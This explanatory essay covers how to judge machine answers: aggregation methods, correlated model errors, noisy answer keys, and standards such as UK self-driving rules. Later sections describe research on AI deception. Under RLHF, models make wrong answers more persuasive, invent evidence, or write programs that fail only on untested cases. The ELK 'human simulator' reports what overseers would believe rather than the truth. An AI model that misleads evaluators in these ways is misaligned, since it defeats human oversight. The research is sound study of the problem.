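| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Any method that uses only votes and confidence has to treat the two questions alike, so it gets one wrong. The predictions differ because people in this example start with different shared information about each question. They think beforehand that Philadelphia is probably the capital and Columbia probably isn't.

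Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items: state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the items where they also measured confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It also made fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, but that difference could have been due to chance.

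The method made 48% fewer errors than a majority vote on questions about state capitals, but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. On most general-knowledge questions, people predicted a nearly even split, and in such cases the method usually gives the same answer as the majority.

The art prices show how a majority can be less accurate than its members. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly judging that it was worth more than $30,000, but the majority vote was correct only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and so leaned towards a low price. That is sensible for one person, but a vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. The new method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

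Prelec and colleagues prove that the method selects the best answer given the available evidence, provided that respondents reason ideally and start from the same background information. That answer can still be false if the evidence is misleading, and real respondents may not meet these assumptions. If 3% of people say the Earth is flat and the group predicts 2%, the surprisingly popular answer is that the Earth is flat. People can also manipulate the result by predicting too few votes for the answer they want to win, although the researchers describe a way to reward honest replies. The method seems most useful when a minority has knowledge that most people lack, as with Harrisburg, but people using it need other evidence that such a minority exists.

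### Panels of language models

Consulting several language models may provide little more evidence than consulting one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with an average of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the errors rose and fell exactly together. Leaving out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made almost no difference. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

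If *n* judges are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts reduces random error as much as averaging forecasts from *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges would.

| Correlation between errors | Three judges are worth | Ten judges are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2, typical of people | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
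| 0.77, the three models | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The comparison with people needs some care because the human figures come from other research, and some of the correlation may reflect the questions rather than the models. If nobody could have foreseen an event, every sensible forecaster will have given it a low probability and erred in the same direction. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models might differ.

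*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question when both are wrong, which is less affected by surprising events. If two models guessed at random among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. The models' errors were correlated, and substantially more so when the models were more accurate or came from the same developer or base architecture.

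Better models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are more likely to be the same, which makes it harder to check one good model with others. Common training material is one possible cause. Another, raised in the study, is that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and better models tend to choose those.

Disagreement between two models can expose a mistake, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, particularly if both come from the same developer. A person who looks up the answer in a source neither model has used could well provide more independent evidence than another ten models.

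## Scoring machine answers against human answers

Suppose a developer has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and an answer key from one person, who is right 90% of the time. She uses the key to score a machine that is right 95% of the time. If the machine's errors are independent of the person's, both are right on 855 questions and both are wrong on 5. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question match, so the machine scores 86%. The developer marks its other 140 answers wrong, 95 of them only because the key is wrong.

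Suppose the answer key to a set of yes-or-no questions was written by a person who got 90% of them right. A second person who is equally accurate, but whose mistakes are independent of the first person's, would score about 82% against that key. A machine that never made a mistake would score 90%, while a machine that copied every answer in the key, including the wrong ones, would score 100%.

The developer could ask two more people, each also right 90% of the time, and keep only the questions on which all three agree. All three are right on 72.9% of the questions and wrong on 0.1%, so she discards 27% of them. On those she keeps, the agreed answer is almost always true, and the machine scores about 95%. She could instead keep every question and use the majority's answer, which is right 97% of the time.

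| Who takes the test | Answers that are true | Score against one person | Score against the majority of three | Score where all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine with independent errors | 95% | 86% | 92% | 95% |
| Another person | 90% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Machine that never errs | 100% | 90% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Machine that copies the first person | 90% | 100% | 91% | 100% |

The copying machine still gets full marks in the last column because it differs from the other two people only where they disagree with the first person, and the developer has thrown those questions out. To expose it, she would need three people whose answers it hasn't learned. It would score 90% on the questions where those three agreed.

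### What the calculation assumes

The arithmetic assumes that each question has a definite answer and that the machine and the people err independently. If the machine and all three people share a misconception, they will agree on the wrong answer, and the developer will count it as correct. The yes-or-no format matters less, since with four options and randomly chosen wrong answers, the machine's score against one person would still be about 86%.

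The calculation also assumes that every question is equally hard, which is rarely true. Suppose instead that four fifths of the questions are easy, and that people and the machine are both right on 99% of those. On the hard fifth, people are right 54% of the time and the machine 79%. Overall, people are still right 90% of the time and the machine 95%. Three people now agree on 83% of the questions, but only about 6% of those are hard. Scored against the agreed answers, the machine gets 96.4% and another person gets 96.0%, so the measured gap is 0.4 points when the real one is five.

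Going back to one person's answer key doesn't help, because that key is little better than chance on the hard questions. The machine scores 88.9% against it, and another person scores 88.5%. To see that the machine is better, the developer needs more accurate answers to the hard questions, perhaps from someone who has time to look them up.

### Correcting a score for known errors

A developer who knows how often her key is wrong can work backwards from a score to the true accuracy. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this for tests in which the judge is itself a language model. They use the relation:

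measured failure rate = F + (T − F) × true failure rate

T is the share of wrong answers that the judge marks as wrong, and F is the share of correct answers that it marks as wrong. In the first example, T is 90% and F is 10%. A true failure rate of 5% therefore produces a measured failure rate of 10% + (90% − 10%) × 5% = 14%, which gives the score of 86%.

In practice, developers have to estimate T and F. Feng and colleagues use a small set of answers that people have labelled, then make the test stricter to allow for errors in the estimates. Suppose a developer wants at most a 5% risk of approving a machine that fails 10% of the time or more, and a judge has marked 10,000 of the machine's answers. If she knew T and F exactly, she could approve the machine as long as its measured failure rate was below about 17%. If she estimates them from 200 labelled answers, of which 10 are wrong, the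 limit falls to about 14%, and the machine in the example would only just pass. Feng and colleagues also show that when the judge is too inaccurate, the developer does better to rely on the small labelled set alone.

This correction treats the human labels as true. If the people who labelled the 200 answers made mistakes, the estimates of T and F will be wrong too. Dawid and Skene's method estimates error rates without a trusted answer key, but it needs judges who err independently.

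### When the answer key is a majority vote

For many questions, the answer key is whatever most experts said. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked out what an expert should expect to score against such a key. They assume that a new expert is as likely to give the majority's answer as the experts on the panel were, and that experts don't influence one another. The expert's expected score is then the rate at which experts agree with the majority.

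If three of five doctors see an enlarged heart on an X-ray and the answer key records the majority view, a sixth doctor has a 60% chance of matching the key. On 100 questions like this, her chance of scoring 80% or more is about 1 in 60,000, however good she is. She would score 60% on average, compared with 50% for someone tossing a coin, so the test barely separates the two.

Elangovan and colleagues checked this on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had independently recorded whether each X-ray showed each of 12 findings, and the majority's answer served as the answer key. Three other radiologists and three AI models then labelled the same X-rays. Averaged over the findings, the three radiologists matched the key 95% of the time when all five of the original radiologists had agreed, and 63% when only three had. The theory predicts 100% and 60%. The first figure is probably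 below 100% because a sixth radiologist can disagree even when five agree.

The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the key for three of the findings. Support devices are objects such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Finding | Who | Three of five agreed | All five agreed | All X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | Radiologists | 62 | 96 | 86 |
| | Gemini 3 | 59 | 89 | 81 |
| Enlarged heart | Radiologists | 66 | 98 | 81 |
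| | Gemini 3 | 63 | 91 | 75 |
| Support devices | Radiologists | 67 | 98 | 93 |
| | Gemini 3 | 62 | 72 | 72 |

The theory also predicts, from the original panel's votes alone, that the radiologists would score 87%, 81% and 92% overall on the three findings. They actually scored 86%, 81% and 93%. Their lower score on enlarged hearts therefore reflects how much the original panel disagreed about hearts, and has little to do with the skill of the three radiologists who took the test.

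For support devices, the model trailed by 26 points where the panel was unanimous and by 5 points where it was split three to two. The split group had only 50 X-rays, so a 5-point difference could be chance. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that a test with many disputed labels can make a weak system look as good as an expert. They recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, especially when overall scores are below 80%.

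Their most striking example, on enlarged hearts, is weaker than it looks. It uses F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that were correct. Over all the X-rays, Gemini 3 had an F1 of 0.66, close to the radiologists' 0.68. Where the panel was unanimous, the model's F1 fell to 0.35, while the radiologists' was 0.70. That group had 162 X-rays, and only about 6 of them showed an enlarged heart according to the key. The published rates imply that the model found 4 of the 6 and raised 13 false alarms. The result for support devices is much better evidence, because it uses 345 X-rays with unanimous labels, nearly half of them positive.

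Elangovan and colleagues also reanalysed about 200,000 German mammograms, each read by two doctors. They had no extra doctor to test, so they randomly picked one of the labels used to make the answer key and treated it as a human's answer. Where both doctors had agreed, this stand-in scored 100% and the AI scored 58%. The 100% is meaningless because a label that helped make a unanimous key has to match it.

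A machine can match the majority answer more often than individual experts do. If each radiologist agrees with the majority on 60% of a set of X-rays, a machine that had learned which answer most radiologists prefer could still score 100%. It would look much better than any radiologist, even if it had learned nothing about hearts that radiologists don't already know.

Scoring a machine only on X-rays that radiologists read unanimously leaves out the disputed cases, as does keeping only the questions on which three people agree. If a machine could recognise faint signs of disease that divide radiologists, its advantage would be in those disputed cases. Showing that advantage would take other evidence, such as later diagnoses.

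### How good the human labels are

Elangovan and colleagues could see where the experts disagreed because they had five labels for each X-ray. When a test has only one label per item, nobody can tell from the labels which ones are doubtful.

*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined human labels of whether summaries are faithful to their source documents. By the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if the document supports every sentence in it. Checking each sentence is tedious, and the researchers suspected that people pass a summary when most of it is right. They asked five language models to judge each sentence separately in four widely used datasets. On two datasets, the human labels fitted the average of the sentence verdicts better than they fitted the strict rule, whichever model gave the verdicts. On the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

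That evidence is indirect, and the models make mistakes too. The researchers therefore sampled summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models flagged the same sentence as unfaithful. A human reviewer compared 78 of these sentences with the original documents and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. Depending on the dataset, between 2% and 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful contained a sentence flagged by all five models. The sample was small, but it shows that some labels are wrong by the datasets' own definition.

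Errors in human labels can reverse the ranking of two machine checkers. Suppose people have marked 100 summaries as accurate, but 10 contain a false sentence. A checker that flags exactly those 10 scores 90% against the human labels, while one that flags nothing scores 100%.

Researchers often choose a language model as a judge because its ratings correlate with human ratings. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, point out that this correlation shows little if the human ratings don't measure what they should. People and machines can also be given different tasks. In SummEval, a popular set of rated summaries, people compared five summaries at a time and rated their fluency from 1 to 5. Later papers used the set to test machine judges but asked them to rate one summary at a time or to choose between two, and some used scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. One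 paper gave its machine judge no definition of fluency. When a machine and a person disagree under these conditions, the difference in tasks may be the only reason.

Readers often can't find out what the human raters did. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from language-technology conferences in which people had rated long machine-written texts. They looked for 20 details that another team would need to repeat or interpret the work. Only about half included the raters' instructions, and about half explained why they measured those qualities. Very few explained how the researchers decided how many ratings to collect. Readers can't judge how far to trust the ratings without such details, even if the ratings are right.

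Mei and colleagues had to rely on human judgement too. In a check on five papers, their annotators agreed with the lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions, even though most were only about whether a paper mentioned something. The study's counts suggest that human evaluation is becoming less common. Among papers on long texts, the share that used it fell from 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, while the use of language models as judges seems to have grown.

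A simple way to test human raters is to include some answers of known quality. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, had five people compare each machine-written line of dialogue with a professional writer's line. The researchers hid some rewordings of the writer's line and some randomly chosen lines among the machine lines. The raters gave the rewordings the highest marks and the random lines the lowest. This shows that the raters could tell very good lines from very bad ones, but not how accurately they judged the lines in between.

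Even answer keys written by specialists need correcting. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, and OpenAI's audits of coding tests found that many rejected correct solutions. Such errors matter more as machines improve. A key with 5% of its answers wrong would have made little difference to Egan's survey. But on yes-or-no questions, a machine that is right 99% of the time would score only 94% against such a key, and five sixths of the answers marked wrong would be correct.

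### Learning to copy human mistakes

Developers also train machines on human answers, and whether a machine learns the mistakes in them depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose the person who wrote the answers makes random mistakes on 10% of the questions. Nothing in a question shows whether she got it wrong, so the best guess at her answer is the correct one, and a machine trained to match her does best by answering correctly. But if she is wrong about every question on a particular subject, a machine can match her more often by learning her mistakes.

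Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use the term "human simulator" for a machine that learns to give the answers a person would give. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating equipment too complicated for the diamond's owner to follow. The owner watches through a camera, but a thief could steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still shows it. A system that can predict what the camera will show must somehow represent the tampering, so the owner would like to ask it whether the diamond is really there.

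To train the system to answer, developers use cases simple enough for people to be sure what happened. Two different ways of answering would do equally well on these cases. A "direct translator" reports what the system's own model of the vault implies. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

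A few systematic mistakes in the training labels would favour the simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 10,000 cases in a predictable way, the simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the translator matches 9,990.

Christiano and colleagues thought developers could probably deal with such mistakes. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, use another AI system to point out how the person might be mistaken, and recheck the few labels that most affect training. The harder problem, in the researchers' view, is that the translator and the simulator get the same score even when the labels are perfect, so training on those labels doesn't favour the honest one.

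### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. The first model can raise its ratings by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing.

People's approval of a model's answers can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and people approve 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 64%. If training makes its wrong answers more persuasive, so that people approve 65% of them, the approval rate rises to 74%, even though the model is still right 60% of the time.

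Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect using two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers checked the verdicts on the passages against answers from people who had no time limit, and the verdicts on the programs against a much larger set of tests.

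The researchers trained the reading model once with ratings of answers to this kind of question and once with general ratings of chatbot replies. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, which roughly imitated how the students checked programs.

| | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors before training | Evaluators' errors after training |
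|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, general ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly any more accurate after training. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after training. The share of evaluators who accepted a wrong answer rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Some arguments quoted the passage selectively or invented evidence, and some programs were harder to read and failed only on cases that the students didn't test.

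Later work casts doubt on these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one of the experiments, repeated it, and found no evidence for the original claims. One experiment doesn't show that the effect never occurs, and they don't dispute that training on approval can reward misleading answers. But the percentages in the table are poor evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary training. The original study also used small models from 2023, and its evaluators worked under tight time limits. People with more time, or with tools to check the answers, might be much harder to mislead.

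### An impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proves that under certain conditions no form of feedback can guarantee honest answers, which a failed replication can't establish. It defines a truthful answer as one that is true and an honest answer as the machine's own best guess. For example, a football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman gives an honest decision that isn't truthful.

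One paper considers an evaluator who rewards whatever answer she thinks is most likely true, and a machine that always finds the behaviour with the highest expected reward, even when its surroundings change. The paper proves two results about this setup.

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the machine can learn to predict, every such machine ends up giving the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess.
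- If she makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may produce either an honest machine or one that simulates her. This holds if the training method has no preference among machines that do equally well in training.

A software engineer might label simple programs as correct or faulty without a single mistake. A machine trained on her labels could learn to recognise faulty programs, or programs that she would call faulty. Either way, its answers would match all her labels on the simple programs. The results would differ only on programs whose faults are too subtle for her to find, and she can't provide reliable labels for those.

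The second result is almost obvious given the condition about preference. If two machines behave identically in training and nothing favours either, training could produce either one. The theorem is useful mainly for showing which assumptions a successful method would have to break.

That condition is also the easiest to question. Real training methods do favour some patterns, because networks learn some more easily than others. If honest answering were the easier pattern, training might usually produce it. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty from such methods, but it doesn't show that honest machines are unlikely, because it gives no probability for either outcome. It also doesn't apply to an evaluator who would be right in every situation, though no such person exists for hard questions.

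In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues state the conclusion more broadly, as a limit on any feedback that depends only on how a machine behaves, but their formal result still requires the condition about preference. Developers might avoid this limit by examining a model's internal computations, for example with probes designed to detect truth, although those probes can detect some other property instead.

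The first result is stronger, because it applies to every machine of the kind described, but its assumptions are stricter. The machine has to be an ideal optimiser, which no real system is. Its answers mustn't affect anything except its reward, and the best way to answer has to change when the surroundings do. The evaluator's mistakes have to be predictable, and Friedl and colleagues accept that a machine may still have an incentive to be honest if they are random. Their framework covers only questions about the value of some quantity or fact, and assumes that people and the machine divide up the world in the same way.

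Within those limits, the theorem explains why more labels of the same kind may not help. A million programs that the engineer can judge correctly are no better than a thousand at separating the two machines. Developers need cases where an evaluator was wrong and someone later discovered the error by other means, such as a program that passed the engineer's review and then crashed.

The person who wrote the key at the start of this section was wrong on 100 of the 1,000 questions. If someone finds and corrects those 100 answers, the machine with independent errors should be right on about 95 of them, while the machine that copied her is right on none. But a machine that had learned to imitate the corrector would also pass this test, and would still repeat any mistakes the corrector had missed.

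## Which standard a machine's answers should meet

Even with a perfect answer key, someone would have to decide whether a machine that is right on 95% of questions is good enough. One possible standard is unanimity, where an answer counts as correct only if nobody competent disputes it. Another is human reliability, where the machine has to be right at least as often as people are. A third requires the machine to be right more often than people are.

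### Requiring that nobody disagrees

Suppose five judges check a machine's answers to yes-or-no questions, and an answer passes only if all five accept it. Each judge is right 90% of the time, and they err independently. A right answer then has a 59% chance of passing (0.9 to the power of 5), so a machine that never made a mistake would fail on 41% of questions. With a hundred such judges, only about one right answer in 38,000 would pass.

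| How often each judge is right | Right answers that pass 5 judges | 20 judges | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

In return, hardly any false answers get through. Five judges who are each right 90% of the time would all accept a false answer only once in 100,000. That is excellent for someone whose only aim is to avoid endorsing falsehoods.

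The test is a poor measure of the machine because the result depends much more on the judges' accuracy than on the machine's. A perfect machine passes 59% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time passes 56% of the time. If the judges' accuracy rose from 90% to 95%, the perfect machine's pass rate would rise to 77%.

When all the judges share a mistake, such as thinking that New York is farther north than Rome, a machine must repeat the mistake to pass.

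Counting only competent judges helps, but someone has to decide who is competent. If she excludes everyone who rejects the answer, the remaining judges will all agree, but their agreement won't be evidence that the answer is correct. If she chooses judges by their qualifications, they will often disagree, as the five radiologists did about enlarged hearts.

The case for unanimity is stronger on contested moral and political questions. If a machine tells millions of people that abortion is wrong, those who disagree can fairly ask what gives its developer the authority to settle the matter. An answer that everyone accepts avoids this complaint, whether or not it is true. But requiring unanimity lets a small group block any answer by disputing it, including answers about vaccines or the shape of the Earth.

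### Silence and caveats

Under a milder rule, the machine would give no answer where people disagree. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out in *Truthful AI* (2021) that a system that makes no statements never breaks a rule against falsehoods, so developers also have to aim for useful answers.

They suggest how a system could answer disputed questions. A system that flatly states that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment would break their rule, because the evidence doesn't support that much confidence. It could instead say that minimum wages don't seem to reduce employment much in most places, and add that many people read the evidence differently. It could also report what surveys of economists have found, much as a knowledgeable journalist would. Its choice of evidence could still be slanted, though a user can ask follow-up questions.

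Evans and colleagues would allow a system to express even an unpopular view with enough caveats, because they want to leave room for challenges to a mistaken consensus. A system could say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They accept that caveats might not protect some users from a very skilful deceiver, and that people could learn to ignore caveats as they ignore terms of service. They expect users to prefer systems that don't heavily qualify every answer.

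People also disagree about which questions are open. Someone who thinks a matter is settled may regard a caveat as a concession to liars, while someone on the other side may be insulted to read that theirs is a minority view. So a developer who chooses silence or caveats still has to judge which disagreements warrant them.

For some machines, silence isn't available. A car approaching a cyclist has to do something, and stopping dead may be the wrong choice.

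### Turing's plea for fair play

In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society, the mathematician Alan Turing objected to demanding perfection from machines. He was answering an argument based on the fact that, for certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. According to the argument, a human mathematician would search for new methods and should eventually reach a decision about any given formula.

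Turing replied that "fair play must be given to the machine". Its designers could let it give occasional wrong answers instead of none. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques. People overlook those blunders and give the mathematician another chance, but would probably show the machine "no mercy". He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He also thought it unfair to compare an untrained machine with a trained mathematician, and wanted machines to have contact with people so that they could adapt to human standards.

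This is a good argument against requiring infallibility, but it concerns whether a machine is intelligent, not whether people should rely on it. A wrong dose can kill a patient, which is far more serious than the afternoon someone may lose to a false start on a proof.

Earlier in the same lecture, Turing asked more of machines than of people. Someone doing a long calculation by hand can usually tell by common sense roughly how accurate the result is. A digital computer has no common sense, so he said mathematicians would have to prove limits on its errors. He also wanted programmers to make the machine frequently check relations that ought to hold, and stop if one failed.

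### Which people, on which questions

Requiring a machine to be "as reliable as people" leaves open which people. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, consider comparing a medical AI system with the best clinicians, the worst, the average or those reasonably available. They choose the best person reasonably available, since a country's best specialist can't make every diagnosis. In practice, that person is often whoever the machine replaces.

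Suppose the best specialist reads 96% of scans correctly, the average doctor 88%, and the doctor on duty at three in the morning 80%. A machine that reads 90% correctly is worse than the specialist but better than the other two. A hospital could reasonably use it at night and still send the daytime scans to the specialist.

The choice of questions matters too. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, gave true answers to 58% of them, compared with 94% for people. A reply such as "I have no comment" counted as true. When only answers that were both true and informative counted, the model scored 21% and people 87%.

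The 94% came from a single participant, so it is weak evidence of how people in general would do. The researchers had also tested an initial batch of questions on GPT-3 and dropped most of those it answered correctly. This made the model look worse than it would have on a random sample, just as trick questions make people look more overconfident than they usually are. Some of the participant's 6% of errors may have been mistakes in the researchers' answer key.

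The comparison is now mainly of historical interest. The questions and answers have been public for years, and newer models may have learned them in training. A score above 94% today would therefore be weak evidence that a model is more truthful than people.

### Errors that do different amounts of harm

A machine can make more mistakes than a person and still do less harm. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans, raises 30 false alarms and misses 10 tumours. A machine reads the same scans, raises 60 false alarms and misses 4 tumours. The machine makes 64 errors and the radiologist 40, but if a missed tumour is more than five times as bad as a false alarm, the machine does less harm. Someone has to decide how much worse a missed tumour is, because that can't be worked out from the number of errors.

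Mainz and colleagues add that speed can matter more than accuracy. They give the example of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection in which each hour's delay in treatment raises the risk of death by roughly 8%. A system called Sepsis Watch can predict sepsis a median of five hours before it becomes clinically apparent. The researchers imagine doctors and a faster but less accurate machine each diagnosing 100 patients.

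| | Correct diagnoses | False alarms | Missed cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 90 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Machine | 80 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All the patients with missed sepsis die, whether the doctors or the machine missed it. Another ten of the doctors' patients die because their correct diagnosis comes too late. The machine's false alarms do little harm, since the usual treatment is antibiotics and fluids, which Mainz and colleagues consider very safe for individual patients.

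These figures are invented and are based on the assumption that early treatment always works. The machine would lose its advantage if five of the patients it diagnosed correctly died anyway. The example also seems misnamed as a case for lower standards, because the machine meets a lower standard of accuracy but a higher standard of patient survival.

Mainz and colleagues' argument from cost does lower the standard for some patients. A hospital could use a cheaper machine that is slightly worse at detecting stomach cancer and spend the savings on other people. They think this is easiest to justify when the money goes to treating a more serious illness. They leave open whether a hospital may accept a few more missed cancers to treat many broken ankles better, because moral theories disagree about such trades.

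### Careful and competent drivers

British law contains a standard that compares machines with people. According to its *Explanatory Notes* (2024), the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* received royal assent on 20 May 2024. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for such vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for British roads to be safer than they would be without self-driving vehicles.

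In June 2026, the government published a draft for consultation in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). The department notes that the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had considered three safety standards for self-driving vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who replied to the Commissions thought the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

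"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than "average", because the average includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. Suppose these drivers do a tenth of all driving and crash ten times as often as careful drivers. A machine that only matched the average would then crash 1.9 times as often as a careful driver.

The Act would allow a higher standard, but the draft requires only that vehicles match a careful and competent driver. The Department for Transport argues that nobody has defined a higher standard. When it asked people to describe one, many listed behaviour that others had listed as careful and competent. A draft United Nations regulation also uses the careful and competent driver as its standard, and the department expects that stricter British rules would delay the vehicles and any safety benefits.

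Some people had suggested a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department decided against this, mainly because for some time Britain will have too few self-driving vehicles to produce enough data. The problem is worst for rare events. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 200 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a fatal crash before anybody could be 95% confident that it was safer.

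The draft instead lists ten principles about how the vehicles should behave, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, so a vehicle can be assessed before it has a long record. But good behaviour in a test doesn't guarantee few crashes. The department expects one to lead to the other, but that is a prediction. The government will have to report every year on how the vehicles perform.

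The department cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, reporting 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. Research on insurance claims, using Waymo's data, found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles. As the department says, these results come from one company and might not carry over to others or to Britain. They also compare the taxis mostly with ordinary drivers, which is the easier test.

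Members of the public moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard in workshops that the department commissioned. They liked it more once they understood that it meant better-than-average driving, though they found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. DG Cities found in a separate report that requiring the vehicles to drive better than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support.

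The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. techUK, an industry association, supports the proposed level and calls it "genuinely demanding" in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. Parliament still has to approve the final statement.

### Avoiding negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues want machines that talk to meet a higher standard than people have to meet. The law and ordinary morality mostly punish people for lying, which requires an intention to deceive. It is unclear whether an AI system has intentions, and a developer could make one whose beliefs nobody can identify. So Evans and colleagues would judge what a system says, regardless of why it says it.

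A rule against all falsehoods would be too strict, because neither the system nor the people checking it can always tell what is false. They therefore propose a rule against "negligent suspected-falsehoods". A statement breaks this rule if it meets two conditions:

- It is unacceptably likely to be false, given everything the evaluators know and how confidently the system expressed it.
- An AI system could feasibly have recognised this at the time, with the information available to it.

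Evaluators can test the second condition by asking other AI systems the same question. Suppose a system that sells hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type. The system is negligent if nearly all similar systems would have answered more accurately or said they didn't know. Evaluators wouldn't excuse a system for being unusually weak, since that would give companies a reason to sell weak ones.

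Another way is to score statements for accuracy from 0 to 1. The evaluators give one score and a set of reference AI systems gives another, and a statement is negligent only if both scores are below some threshold, say 0.3. If the evaluators gave the claim about hats 0.1 and the reference systems gave it 0.2, it would be negligent. If scientists refuted a claim a month after the system made it, the evaluators might give it 0.1 and reference systems that had only the earlier evidence might give it 0.8, so the claim would be false but not negligent.

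Evans and colleagues also want one blatant falsehood to count for more than several half-truths. They suggest subtracting the accuracy score from 1 and raising the result to a power. Without the exponent, four statements that each score 0.75 would together count as much as one that scores 0. If evaluators square the results, the four together count for only a quarter as much.

The standard would rise automatically as AI improved, because the reference systems would improve too. Its weakness is that models often make similar errors, and if all the systems had learned the same mistake, none of them would be negligent for repeating it. Evans and colleagues recognise a similar problem where all the systems in a field have the same incentive to mislead, and suggest that evaluators could train their own system for comparison.

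### Who would decide

Evans and colleagues discuss several possible evaluators, including small groups of experts, large decentralised groups like Wikipedia's editors, and AI systems working alone or with people. Some would certify a system before its release, and others would rule on complaints afterwards. Most checks could be cheap and automatic. A few disputed cases could go to a panel of specialists, or to a jury of ordinary people with time to study the subject. Developers could then tune the automatic checks to predict what the panel or jury would decide.

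In 2021, Evans and colleagues thought that a group of human experts could outperform AI on almost all questions, but they warned that this would change. Evaluators who can't verify a claim must either penalise it, and risk rejecting something true that they didn't know, or accept it, and leave the machine free to make false claims. Mathematicians now face a version of this choice with machine-written proofs of open problems that no computer has checked.

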